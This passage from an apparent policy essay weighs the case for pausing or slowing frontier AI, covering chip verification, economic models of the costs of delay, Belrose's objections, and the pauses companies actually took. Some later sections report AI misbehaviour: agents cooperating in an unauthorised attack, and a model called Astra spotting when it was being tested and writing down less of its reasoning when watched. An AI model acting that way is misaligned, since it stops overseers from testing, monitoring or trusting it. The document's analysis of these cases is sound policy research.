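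So Hodak's charge is probably wrong about the first few years of a pause on the largest training runs, which is what Hendrycks was proposing. It could become right about an indefinite pause, depending mainly on how fast training gets cheaper. Inference-only chips would postpone the problem, because a government has little reason to search for machines that can't be used to violate the pause.

Even a narrow system of checks could give too much power to whoever ran it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to avoid setting up a new regulator that somebody could misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. An authority able to switch off chips could use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Courts and published rules would reduce the danger in a democracy, but an international treaty would also give such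 tools to governments that have neither.

### What is ready and what isn't

Governments could soon control the supply of new chips, because they already do so in part. The Netherlands requires permits for exports of ASML's most advanced machines, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that governments could introduce in about a year to establish whether chips are where their owners say they are, whether the buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for forbidden purposes. The paper is about export controls, but it adds that the same checks could help monitor an international agreement. The United States could also order its own companies to stop large training runs and enforce the order as it enforces other laws, which would require no new technology.

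Proving to a suspicious rival that existing chips aren't training a model will take longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that international proposals depend on tools that don't yet exist "at governance grade", including meters inside chips and ways to verify a training run without revealing its secrets. Fithian says the tools are still in development and will probably take some time to become reliable. In the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, cofounder of the security company Gladstone AI, tells Shapira that the United States has no technology today that would let it confidently verify a Chinese halt. Factories would also need time to switch to inference-only chips, and the old chips would have to remain under guard until then.

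Even with better technology, governments would still have to decide whether they want a halt, who may use the scientific preserves, and how much research they are willing to forbid. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan. Harris thinks a formal treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it, though he can imagine Trump and Xi agreeing to stop after a disaster. Researchers in China have responded to the American calls for a slowdown by asking for targeted safeguards instead, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI Before It Slips Beyond Human* (2026).

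The technical and political problems are also connected, since neither country is likely to agree to a halt it can't verify, and neither has much reason to fund verification if it never expects to agree. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help solve this problem. The letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks for an international effort to develop them (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures now. Its researchers aren't sure slowing down would be worthwhile, but they want the tools to be ready in case it is, because starting to build them during an emergency would probably be too late.

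## Is more AI the only solution to present problems?

Some people argue that even a halt that inspectors could verify would do more harm than good, because enormous numbers of people are already dying. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year, mostly from disease and ageing. If advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths, people who could have been saved would die in each year of delay, even if nobody could identify them. The claim that delay would do great harm still needs to be tested separately from the claim that AI is the only remedy, because the first could be true without the second.

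### The argument that delay has victims

Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver" and thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and intelligent machines could achieve together. He also argues that economic growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since the populations of rich societies are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he thinks only technology can keep growth going. He cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it produces. If AI followed that pattern, nearly all the losses from a delay would fall on the public rather than on AI companies.

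Amodei's case is about speed. *Full speed ahead!*, in which the mathematician Olle Haggstrom criticises both Amodei and Bostrom, describes the central idea of Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" as a century of scientific progress compressed into a decade. If that is right, a one-year delay would postpone about ten years of progress at the ordinary rate.

History offers some support. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points to a chart of life expectancy over the last century. The world wars and the Spanish flu are visible as dips, but better food, sanitation and medicine outweighed them everywhere, including in poor countries. He concludes that delaying technology in general by even a decade does enormous harm.

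AI's record in medicine is much shorter. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins, and two of the people behind it shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Knowing a protein's shape helps researchers look for drugs, but they still have to test whether a drug works in patients. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 29 per cent more breast cancers and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, though, and finding more cancers doesn't prove that fewer women will die. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to design rentosertib, a drug for a deadly lung disease. In a trial with 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The result is promising, but the trial was too small and short to show whether the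 drug saves lives.

These benefits are real but fall far short of preventing half of all deaths. The case for hurrying depends on what much more capable systems might do.

### What would a year's delay cost?

Suppose that 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, and that advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths. A year's delay would then result in 30 million more deaths. But if AI might also kill everybody, a delay that makes this less likely saves lives too. Each percentage point cut from the risk saves 82 million lives on average, so the delay would save as many lives as it loses if it cut the risk by 30 ÷ 82, or about 0.37 percentage points, for example from 10 per cent to 9.63 per cent.

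The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Lives lost through delay | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI prevents half of all deaths; one-year delay | 30 million | 0.37 |
| AI prevents all deaths | 60 million | 0.73 |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 6 million | 0.07 |
| AI prevents half of deaths; ten-year delay | 300 million | 3.7 |
| As in the first row, but each person saved gains 10 years, while extinction costs people 40 years on average | 30 million | 0.09 |
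| As in the first row, but extinction also prevents 8.2 billion future lives | 30 million | 0.18 |

A one-year delay could lead to 30 million more deaths even though no technology would start preventing 30 million deaths a year overnight. Suppose the number of deaths prevented rose by 3 million a year for ten years. The delay would then lead to 3 million more deaths in each of those years, or 30 million in total, though many of them would come later.

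The size of the risk matters more. On the first row's figures, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent can justify a year's delay if the extra work removes only about a twenty-seventh of that risk, but someone who puts it at 0.3 per cent can't justify the delay even if it makes AI perfectly safe. The calculation assumes that delay reduces the risk, which many people dispute.

The sum also leaves out every harm short of extinction. AI might help somebody start a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, or help a dictator stay in power indefinitely. If more time made these less likely, delay would be worth more. But the sum also leaves out the pain and poverty that AI might relieve without preventing a death, and the other catastrophes it might help people avoid.

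### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* and has a probability *δ* of killing everyone. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*.

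Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's consumption, so *v* starts at 6. If AI brings 10 per cent growth with a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss is worth 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and society should go ahead. If the risk is 2 per cent, the expected loss is worth 12 per cent, and society should shut the AI down at once. He says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and experts' estimates of the risk differ by far more than one percentage point.

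Even with a 1 per cent risk, society shouldn't use the AI forever. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and a year of life is worth more dollars. Society should stop when *v* reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on gamma, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If gamma is 2, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain ceiling. Society should then stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. Many economists consider both values reasonable, so the model can't settle the question by itself.

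In a second model, society faces the extinction risk only once, when it adopts AI, and growth then rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year. With gamma at 2, the growth alone justifies a risk of up to 4.9 per cent, and even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent. Longer life makes so much difference because Jones can compare the years gained directly with the years lost to extinction, whereas extra wealth soon stops mattering much. The prospect of curing disease is therefore a much stronger argument for hurrying than the prospect of economic growth.

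Poor people would gain more well-being from growth than rich people would, so in this framework they should accept a larger gamble. The model assumes that everybody shares the growth, but it might not reach poor people.

Jones's models also leave out safety research that could lower the risk while society waits. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* (2024) added pauses to the analysis. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code, and the corrected version showed that a pause was the best choice under some of his assumptions.

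### How fast should society adopt a risky technology?

Jones mostly treats AI as one big gamble. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy that can adopt AI gradually. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that had switched would then be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people should think one less likely. So they should start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, and add the others as they grow more confident.

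Surprisingly, if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's power, society should usually adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Suppose that switching would raise a sector's output by 20 per cent today, and that a disaster would do damage worth twice the sector's output. Suppose also that the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and that society discounts the future by 5 per cent a year. If the new technology improves by 3 per cent a year, switching is worthwhile under the formula only when the yearly chance of being caught in an irreversible disaster is below about 0.21 per cent. If it improves by 4 per cent a year, the limit falls to about 0.13 per cent.

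Acemoglu and Lensman argue that when growth is very fast, most of the benefit lies in the future, so a short delay loses little of it, while a disaster could lose much more. By contrast, optimists usually treat AI's rapid progress as a reason to hurry, because a delay seems to give up so much.

They also find that companies adopt the technology too quickly if they don't pay for all the harm they might do. A government could correct this with a different tax for each sector. If that isn't practical, it could keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

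However, the model covers only the use of a technology, not its invention. A government could apply its conclusions in hospitals and schools while companies kept training better AI systems, and this would not reduce the danger from a system that escaped from its developer. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how many sectors have adopted the technology. If they learn mainly from experience, they learn less when adoption is slow.

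### Russian roulette or surgery?

Bostrom thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics often make. He considers only people alive now and assumes they have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would raise their life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only options are to launch it now or never, and *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching gives people more years on average when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means *x* is below about 97 per cent.

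If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit on acceptable risk would be 33 per cent, which is still far more than most governments would accept from any other technology.

The 97 per cent figure is easy to misuse because it does not account for the option of waiting. A patient who should have an operation eventually may still do better to wait for a more skilled surgeon. Bostrom therefore models a delay in which safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year while people continue to die. According to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is more than nine years, and if it starts at 5 per cent, it is best to launch at once.

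The eight-month answer comes from two nearly equal quantities. A year of research cuts the risk by about 2 percentage points. Each person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, but they lose the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The chance of success is 80 per cent, so the loss is also about 2 points.

But 2.5 per cent a year is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom gets it by spreading the risk of death evenly over 40 years of remaining life, as if a child and a 90-year-old were equally likely to die this year. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. Using that rate in his formula raises the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven is too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but a delay of several years would still beat one of eight months. The simple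 model makes short delays look more than three times as deadly as they are.

His more detailed versions add other considerations, such as that people might care less about years in the distant future. Small changes in what people value can evidently reverse which choice is best. With a risk of 50 per cent that never falls, launching at once is best in the basic model, but never launching is best if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again.

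Bostrom doesn't propose any particular policy, but he offers the motto "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have a system ready to launch, so he would develop AI quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully. He also thinks old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving their interests extra weight would justify moving faster.

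Haggstrom objects that nobody asked these people. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and doubts that the average person would accept even a risk of AI apocalypse far below 95 per cent for the chance to live to 1,000. He also cares about future generations, whom the paper sets aside. A reader of the forum version adds that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality.

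Bostrom replied there that he was working out the consequences of one consideration among several, and that he doesn't hold the view he was analysing. Another reader defended the focus on living people, arguing that how people spend their money and how few children they have suggest that they care much more about their own families than about the distant future. That is fair evidence that people care less about future generations, but it doesn't show that they don't care at all.

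### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement is about what AI would provide. In the models, only a small risk is acceptable if AI mainly makes people richer and each addition to their wealth is worth much less to them than the last. A large risk is acceptable if AI gives people centuries of healthy life, but that benefit is less certain than greater wealth because nobody has shown that AI can extend life by that much.

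The acceptable risk also depends on how much weight future people get, and more weight can either lower or raise it. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work found very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future cuts the risk worth taking for infinite consumption from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would live longer too. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk.

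The models also differ about what waiting achieves. In Jones's main models, it brings no extra safety. Bostrom assumes that it brings steady progress in safety, while Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it brings information about whether the danger is real. Two people who agree about everything else should reach different conclusions if one expects researchers to learn a lot in the next five years and the other expects them to learn almost nothing.

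Finally, both Jones and Bostrom treat a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. An individual who doesn't know whether they will be among the dead faces the same odds either way. But if only 10 per cent die, humanity survives and can recover. Anyone who thinks this matters should accept less risk than is optimal in these models.

### Does it have to be more powerful AI?

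Even if delay does serious harm, it doesn't follow that more powerful AI is the only way to save the people who are dying. Andreessen lists problems that technology has solved, including hunger through the Green Revolution, darkness through electric light and pandemics through vaccines. People solved all of these without AI. If his argument about growth is right, the world needs better technology, but the argument doesn't show which technology.

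Much of the best medical evidence for AI also comes from narrow tools. AlphaFold, the Swedish screening software and the programs behind rentosertib each do a specific job, and companies can improve them without training a superintelligence. Work on them could continue under a ban on larger frontier models, so the ban would do less harm. If narrow tools and ordinary research would prevent 10 million of the 30 million deaths in the worked example, delaying frontier AI by a year would lead to 20 million deaths, and the break-even cut in risk would fall from 0.37 to 0.24 percentage points.

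The division isn't perfect, because general models are also beginning to contribute to research. They can help scientists choose a problem, write code and design the next experiment, which AlphaFold can't do.

Other people die because they can't get remedies that already exist. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year and tuberculosis more than a million, although doctors can prevent or cure most cases with fairly cheap drugs. The obstacles are mostly poverty, weak health services and a lack of political interest. Politics has also held back promising research, including the American trials of strep A vaccines. A more capable AI might design a better malaria drug, but somebody would still have to pay for it and get it to remote villages.

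The same obstacles could slow cures developed with AI. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then more time to reach patients around the world. If hospitals can run only a limited number of trials, getting better AI a year later might delay cures by much less than a year.

Optimists can reply that the alternatives are too small or too slow. Malaria and tuberculosis together cause about 3 per cent of deaths. Most people die of heart disease, cancer and other illnesses that become common with age. Doctors can often postpone these deaths, but they have no treatment for ageing itself. A government that spent more on mosquito nets would save many children but would not help a man of 80 with dementia. Ordinary research may eventually help people with dementia, but probably not in his lifetime.

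This is a good reply, but it supports the claim that AI would be a faster and larger solution, not that it is the only one. It is also most persuasive for ageing, where the evidence that AI will succeed is weakest. For malaria and much of the world's poverty, governments could choose to save lives now, including during a pause in AI development.

### Choosing which technologies to speed up

Buterin shares the optimists' dislike of delay and says arguments for slowing technology make him very uneasy. He also thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. Cleaner air and the recovering ozone layer show that technology can repair the damage it does, but in his view these repairs happened because people chose to pursue them. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer, for example, and decades of concern about the climate helped make solar panels cheap. Companies maximizing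 profit wouldn't have chosen the same priorities on their own.

He makes an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than people's. It might kill everybody, and even if it didn't, people might end up as its pets. A government could also use AI to watch a whole country with very few staff, and would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order.

His alternative is "d/acc", where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. It is a form of differential technological development, with particular concern about who ends up with power. Vaccines and secure software are natural candidates for acceleration because they protect people without giving anybody much control over them. A system that lets one company or government outthink everyone else would be a poor choice, however useful it would be.

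A society that followed this advice would not have to choose between more AI and stagnation. But Buterin admits that the sectors of an economy depend on one another, so slowing even one of them is risky. A frontier model might help its users find security flaws before criminals do, or design a vaccine in a few days, and delaying the model would delay those defences too. Optimists can therefore argue that general AI is the quickest route to protective technology. That may be true of some defences, but governments can pay for vaccine factories, cleaner indoor air and repairs to vulnerable software without waiting for a better model.

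## Would slowing down make AI safer?

A slowdown delays AI's benefits, so people who want one usually argue that AI will be less dangerous if it comes later. Some critics who take the dangers seriously expect the opposite. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She doubted that governments could establish a global pause, and thought the institutions needed to enforce one would make permanent worldwide tyranny more likely. Most of her essay is about the pause she considered realistic, in which some Western countries stop, other countries continue, and hardware keeps improving.

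### A jump when the pause ends

Hardware overhang is the computing power that builds up during a pause in AI development. Belrose assumes that the computing power a dollar buys will keep doubling every two and a half years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. A dollar would then buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If a government lifted a long pause all at once, developers could quickly train far more powerful models. Belrose thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from leaps like this, because they leave researchers little time to find and correct one system's faults before the next arrives.

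Suppose that without a pause, developers would make one large advance at the end of each of the next four years, and that after a three-year pause they would catch up completely by making one every three months in the fourth year. The last advance comes on the same date either way. With the pause, researchers get three years and three months with today's model instead of one year, but only three months with each of the next three models instead of a year. The pause makes AI safer only if the extra time with today's model is worth more for safety than the lost time with the next three.

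In the worst case, AI development would catch up completely after a pause. But training a model takes months, and developers learn from each model before they design the next. A government could slow this further by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Belrose replies that even then, the hardware available for training would improve faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians probably wouldn't keep to a careful schedule.

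Her objection is much stronger against a long pause than a short one. At the rate of improvement she uses, a dollar would buy about 15 per cent more computing power after six months and 74 per cent more after two years. Companies would also have more chips if factories kept making them, but the jump after a six-month pause would probably be no bigger than the progress they would have made without the pause. Pacing creates even less overhang because developers use much of the new hardware as it arrives.

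Belrose also expected that a realistic pause would not restrict hardware research, because chips have many other uses. Legislators have since taken more interest in hardware. In March 2026, Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres. Leicht criticises the bill in *Press Play To Continue*. Such a ban would limit the number of machines running in the United States, though chip designs could still improve. The "hardwired pause" would go further by ending the production of chips that can train frontier models.

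Belrose also assumed that AI progress would be gradual unless a pause disturbed it. That assumption looks weaker if AI is already speeding up its own development, as Amodei says, because sudden leaps might then come even without a pause. But an overhang would also be more dangerous in that case, since AI systems that do research could use a large stock of idle chips to run many experiments at once.

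### Who would fall behind

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, includes the objection that a pause would make the companies that care most about safety fall behind the others, because they are the most likely to obey it. Likewise, if America paused and China didn't, America would resume with a smaller lead and no benefit from the pause.

For companies, this objection applies mainly to voluntary pauses, because a law could bind careless American developers as well as careful ones. Competition can also make careful companies less careful when nobody pauses. Rodriguez, in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

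Amodei believes that a careful company can improve its rivals by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Setting an example works best for the leading company, but he concedes that it works to some extent for others. A careful company that fell a little behind would therefore lose only some of its influence.

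A compulsory slowdown might even help the careful company if it is already ahead, because the rule could keep every developer in its current position. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed a slowdown. The benefit to the leader doesn't make such a rule bad, but it is a good reason to have someone else write the rule.

For countries, the length of the pause matters most. The United States could pause for six months and probably keep some of its lead, but a ten-year pause would need China to join.

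### Work that moves out of sight

Belrose expects some developers to respond to a pause by secretly training models, using remote hardware in countries that haven't paused. Belrose also expects the least careful researchers to join foreign companies and legal laboratories to exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model. Leicht adds that a pause in the United States alone would eventually move the chips, money and talent elsewhere, perhaps beyond the reach of any democracy.

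Six months would leave little time to evade a pause. Matching Astra in secret would take something like 100,000 chips, and few companies would rebuild their data centres abroad to escape a rule that would soon expire. Over ten years, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would make hiding much easier, as Belrose also says.

Research can move out of public view without breaking any law, though. Leicht expects that bargaining in Congress might restrict the release of new models but leave companies free to develop them internally, where fewer outsiders could see the progress. Amodei's proposed legislation is meant to prevent this. It would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and it would let the government block either step. Lifland, who wants much stricter limits, supports both provisions.

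### A pause that never ends, or ends too soon

Belrose predicts that lifting a pause would become a culture-war issue with almost no connection to the state of safety research, and that governments would face growing pressure to lift it quickly as other countries caught up. Either could happen, but they call for opposite precautions. A fixed end date makes a permanent pause less likely, whereas a requirement to prove safety first makes an early end less likely.

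Lifland wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, so he wouldn't necessarily call a ban a failure if it lasted for decades because nobody could prove AI safe. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or who expects AI to save many lives soon, would see that ban as a disaster.

Leicht's main worry is that a bad version of a pause would pass first. The American pause movement includes people who worry about jobs, the environment and the power of technology companies, all causes with larger constituencies than catastrophic risk. He expects politicians to pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the treaty for later. Since a pause without a treaty could drive development abroad, he thinks partial success would be worse than none. Belrose made a similar point in the comments on her essay, replying to a proposal for a temporary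 national pause that nobody should assume it would lead to a global one.

This is a strong objection to a national ban with no end date, but a weaker one to a short pause, because the industry would have little time to move. Leicht also wrote that the campaign had no moderate wing that could benefit from its pressure, and that centrist Democrats were rejecting its whole premise. By the end of November, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was asking for federal speed limits on AI research, close to a moderate version of the campaigners' demand. He gave other reasons for his change of mind, so the campaign may not have influenced him, but it evidently didn't make moderate proposals impossible.

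### Can researchers work without stronger models?

Belrose argues that safety research makes progress when researchers build a system, see what goes wrong and try to correct it. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to GPT-4 and weaker models, which she thought developers could already align pretty well.

Belrose uses the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as a test. Alignment researchers then had no general-purpose system to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran occasional toy experiments. She thinks this achieved very little and spread some misleading ideas. Once capable language models existed, companies learned to use people's ratings of their answers to make them more helpful and less harmful. *The Checklist*, an account of Anthropic's safety strategy, also describes access to frontier technology as essential to the company's safety work, and staying near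 the frontier as perhaps its top priority.

This is fairly good evidence that alignment researchers need realistic models, although a company that sells frontier models has an obvious interest in believing it. It is weaker evidence against a pause, because researchers would still have today's models, and nothing like them existed before 2020. As Rodriguez says, companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and researchers could keep studying the existing ones.

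Belrose was right that researchers could learn only so much from GPT-4. They could observe hundreds of agents cooperating in an unauthorised attack only after developers had built much more capable systems. If development had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, researchers would have had to study that problem largely in theory. But by the same reasoning, a pause is more useful now that the stronger systems exist.

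### What would they do with the time?

Amodei rejects the pause proposed in 2023 but calls for a slowdown in 2026 because, he says, the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. In 2023, AI models couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. Studying these dangers then, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can look for the causes and test remedies. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

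NDTV Profit lists four uses he has in mind: better day-to-day operations, alignment research, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

Operations are the easiest to improve with more time. Thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. Closer monitoring might have caught this without any scientific breakthrough. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly for such work. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Anthropic has also moved sensitive training to isolated computers and addressed more than 18,000 internal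 vulnerabilities. These figures come from Anthropic and measure effort better than safety, since a single serious flaw could matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

Interpretability is harder, and nobody can say whether another year would be enough for it. Belrose was optimistic in 2023 because developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. But reading the numbers isn't the same as understanding them, and three years later the methods for understanding them are still limited.

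Models have become harder to test as they have improved. Rodriguez reports that Astra detected it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. There is plenty of useful work to do on testing, but more time for it won't help if a company can ignore an inconclusive result.

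Amodei's comparison with bacteria also raises a problem for his position. If GPT-4 was too simple for researchers to learn much from it about today's agents, today's agents may be too simple for them to learn much about superintelligence. He could answer that once a model can deceive its testers, it resembles its successors enough to be worth studying, as mice resemble people enough to be useful in medicine. That is plausible, but it is a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

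Researchers will probably run out of things to learn from any one generation of models. Suppose that AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, that studying present models could remove at most half of that risk, and that each year of study removes half of what is left to remove. The first year would cut the risk by 5 percentage points, the second by 2.5, and the next eight together by about 2.5 more. A pause of a year or two would bring most of the benefit. To learn much more, researchers would then need a slightly stronger model, which they would get if development were paced rather than paused. A ten-year pause makes more sense if researchers could discover new methods without stronger models.

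### Rules that could have come earlier

Extra time in 2023 would have helped governments even if researchers had nothing to study. Karpf, who thinks rules shape what companies build, calls a race between a few unregulated companies a recipe for the worst possible outcomes.

In testimony to the US Senate in July 2023, Amodei (2023) urged legislators to set policy for where the technology would be in two to three years, which meant 2025 or 2026. In a more recent essay, he explains why early laws might have failed and created a lot of pointless paperwork. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic could foresee that AI might help somebody make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but it was less clear what form these dangers would take or how to test for them.

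This is a good reason not to have written detailed safety tests in 2023. But a government could have trained inspectors, required companies to report serious incidents and compiled a register of large chip clusters without knowing exactly what would go wrong. Such institutions take years to build, so a government that waits until the danger is clear may not have them in time. Amodei himself mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the problem that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

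Governments had made only modest progress by 2026, at least in the United States. California passed a law on frontier AI, SB 53, but thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for the law and keeps another that it treats as the real one. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop the states from regulating AI without replacing state rules with federal ones. Leicht was more positive in March 2026, when he thought that work on transparency and whistle-blower protection was going pretty well and that independent assessment was getting started. Anthropic and OpenAI have since let in outside evaluators, though thezvi says the evaluators get less access than the companies promised. In November Amodei was still having to propose that the government should be able to block a dangerous model.

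In three years, outsiders therefore gained more information about AI companies but little power to stop them. Another year might bring the same result unless legislators used it to pass binding rules. But legislators spent those three years trying to regulate a technology that kept changing, and a pause would at least keep it from changing while they worked.

### Is a year or two enough?

People who want a longer stop doubt that researchers could learn enough in the time Amodei hopes for. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and believes making the risk very small would take many years. thezvi thinks AI companies have no real plan for keeping control and that the least bad option is not to build superintelligence at all. Some people inside the companies are worried too. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes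 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed "for much longer".

Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the value of an extra year. If it cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent, that would be a large reduction, but the remaining risk would still be higher than almost any regulator would accept. They do disagree about Amodei's further claim that the right choices can make the risks very small.

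Much depends on whether AI can do the safety research. If it can, a year might produce what would take people decades. Lifland has taken this possibility into account and calls the companies' plans for it nebulous. People would also need to trust the AI before it had helped them make AI trustworthy. *The Checklist* accepts this and sets the goal of largely solving one part of alignment for the first such systems by the time they can automate much of research. People can check some of an AI's work fairly easily, such as a software flaw it has found, but it would be much harder to check its argument that a system more capable than any person is safe.

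The same AI could also speed up capabilities research, which would bring the dangerous systems sooner. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to prevent this by keeping a new model out of capabilities research for 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimated the delay this would cause if it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. In its median forecast, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. With Anthropic's 14-day version, the delays would be about two and four weeks. These forecasts are very uncertain, but even the longest delay is less than half a year. Checkpoints could add time if models failed them.

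Delaying a single training run gains much less time. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it suspects this is slightly too low. The delay is so short because the company's other research continues. If every company stopped both training and other research for six months, that could delay dangerous systems by nearly six months, minus any time they made up afterwards. That could be longer than the delay from the proposed waiting period, but still far short of the many years Lifland thinks researchers need.

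## Has anyone actually paused or slowed AI?

As far as the public knows, no leading AI company has stopped all its training and research for six months. But OpenAI and Anthropic both halted part of their work during 2026, and some towns, professions and regulators have refused to host or use AI. Decisions like these are better evidence of whether people treat stopping as a real choice than essays and interviews are.

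### The pause that nobody took

The open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose one if the companies didn't act quickly. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and no government imposed one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Musk, who had signed the letter, was setting up an AI company, xAI, which released its first chatbot that November.

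Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. This wasn't a pause, because OpenAI was following its own schedule and kept improving GPT-4. Companies always have gaps between large training runs, and an outsider can't easily tell such a gap from a decision to hold back.

OpenAI proposed a yearly limit on growth in AI capability in 2023, and afterward kept discussing a slowdown as something the world might choose later. Das (2025) reports in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* that the company wanted safety research to inform decisions such as whether to slow development while researchers studied self-improving systems. In 2026, according to The Decoder, OpenAI called for an international body that could slow AI development. None of these proposals required OpenAI to slow down before others agreed to.

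Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if it didn't have adequate safeguards for its models. Anthropic removed that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

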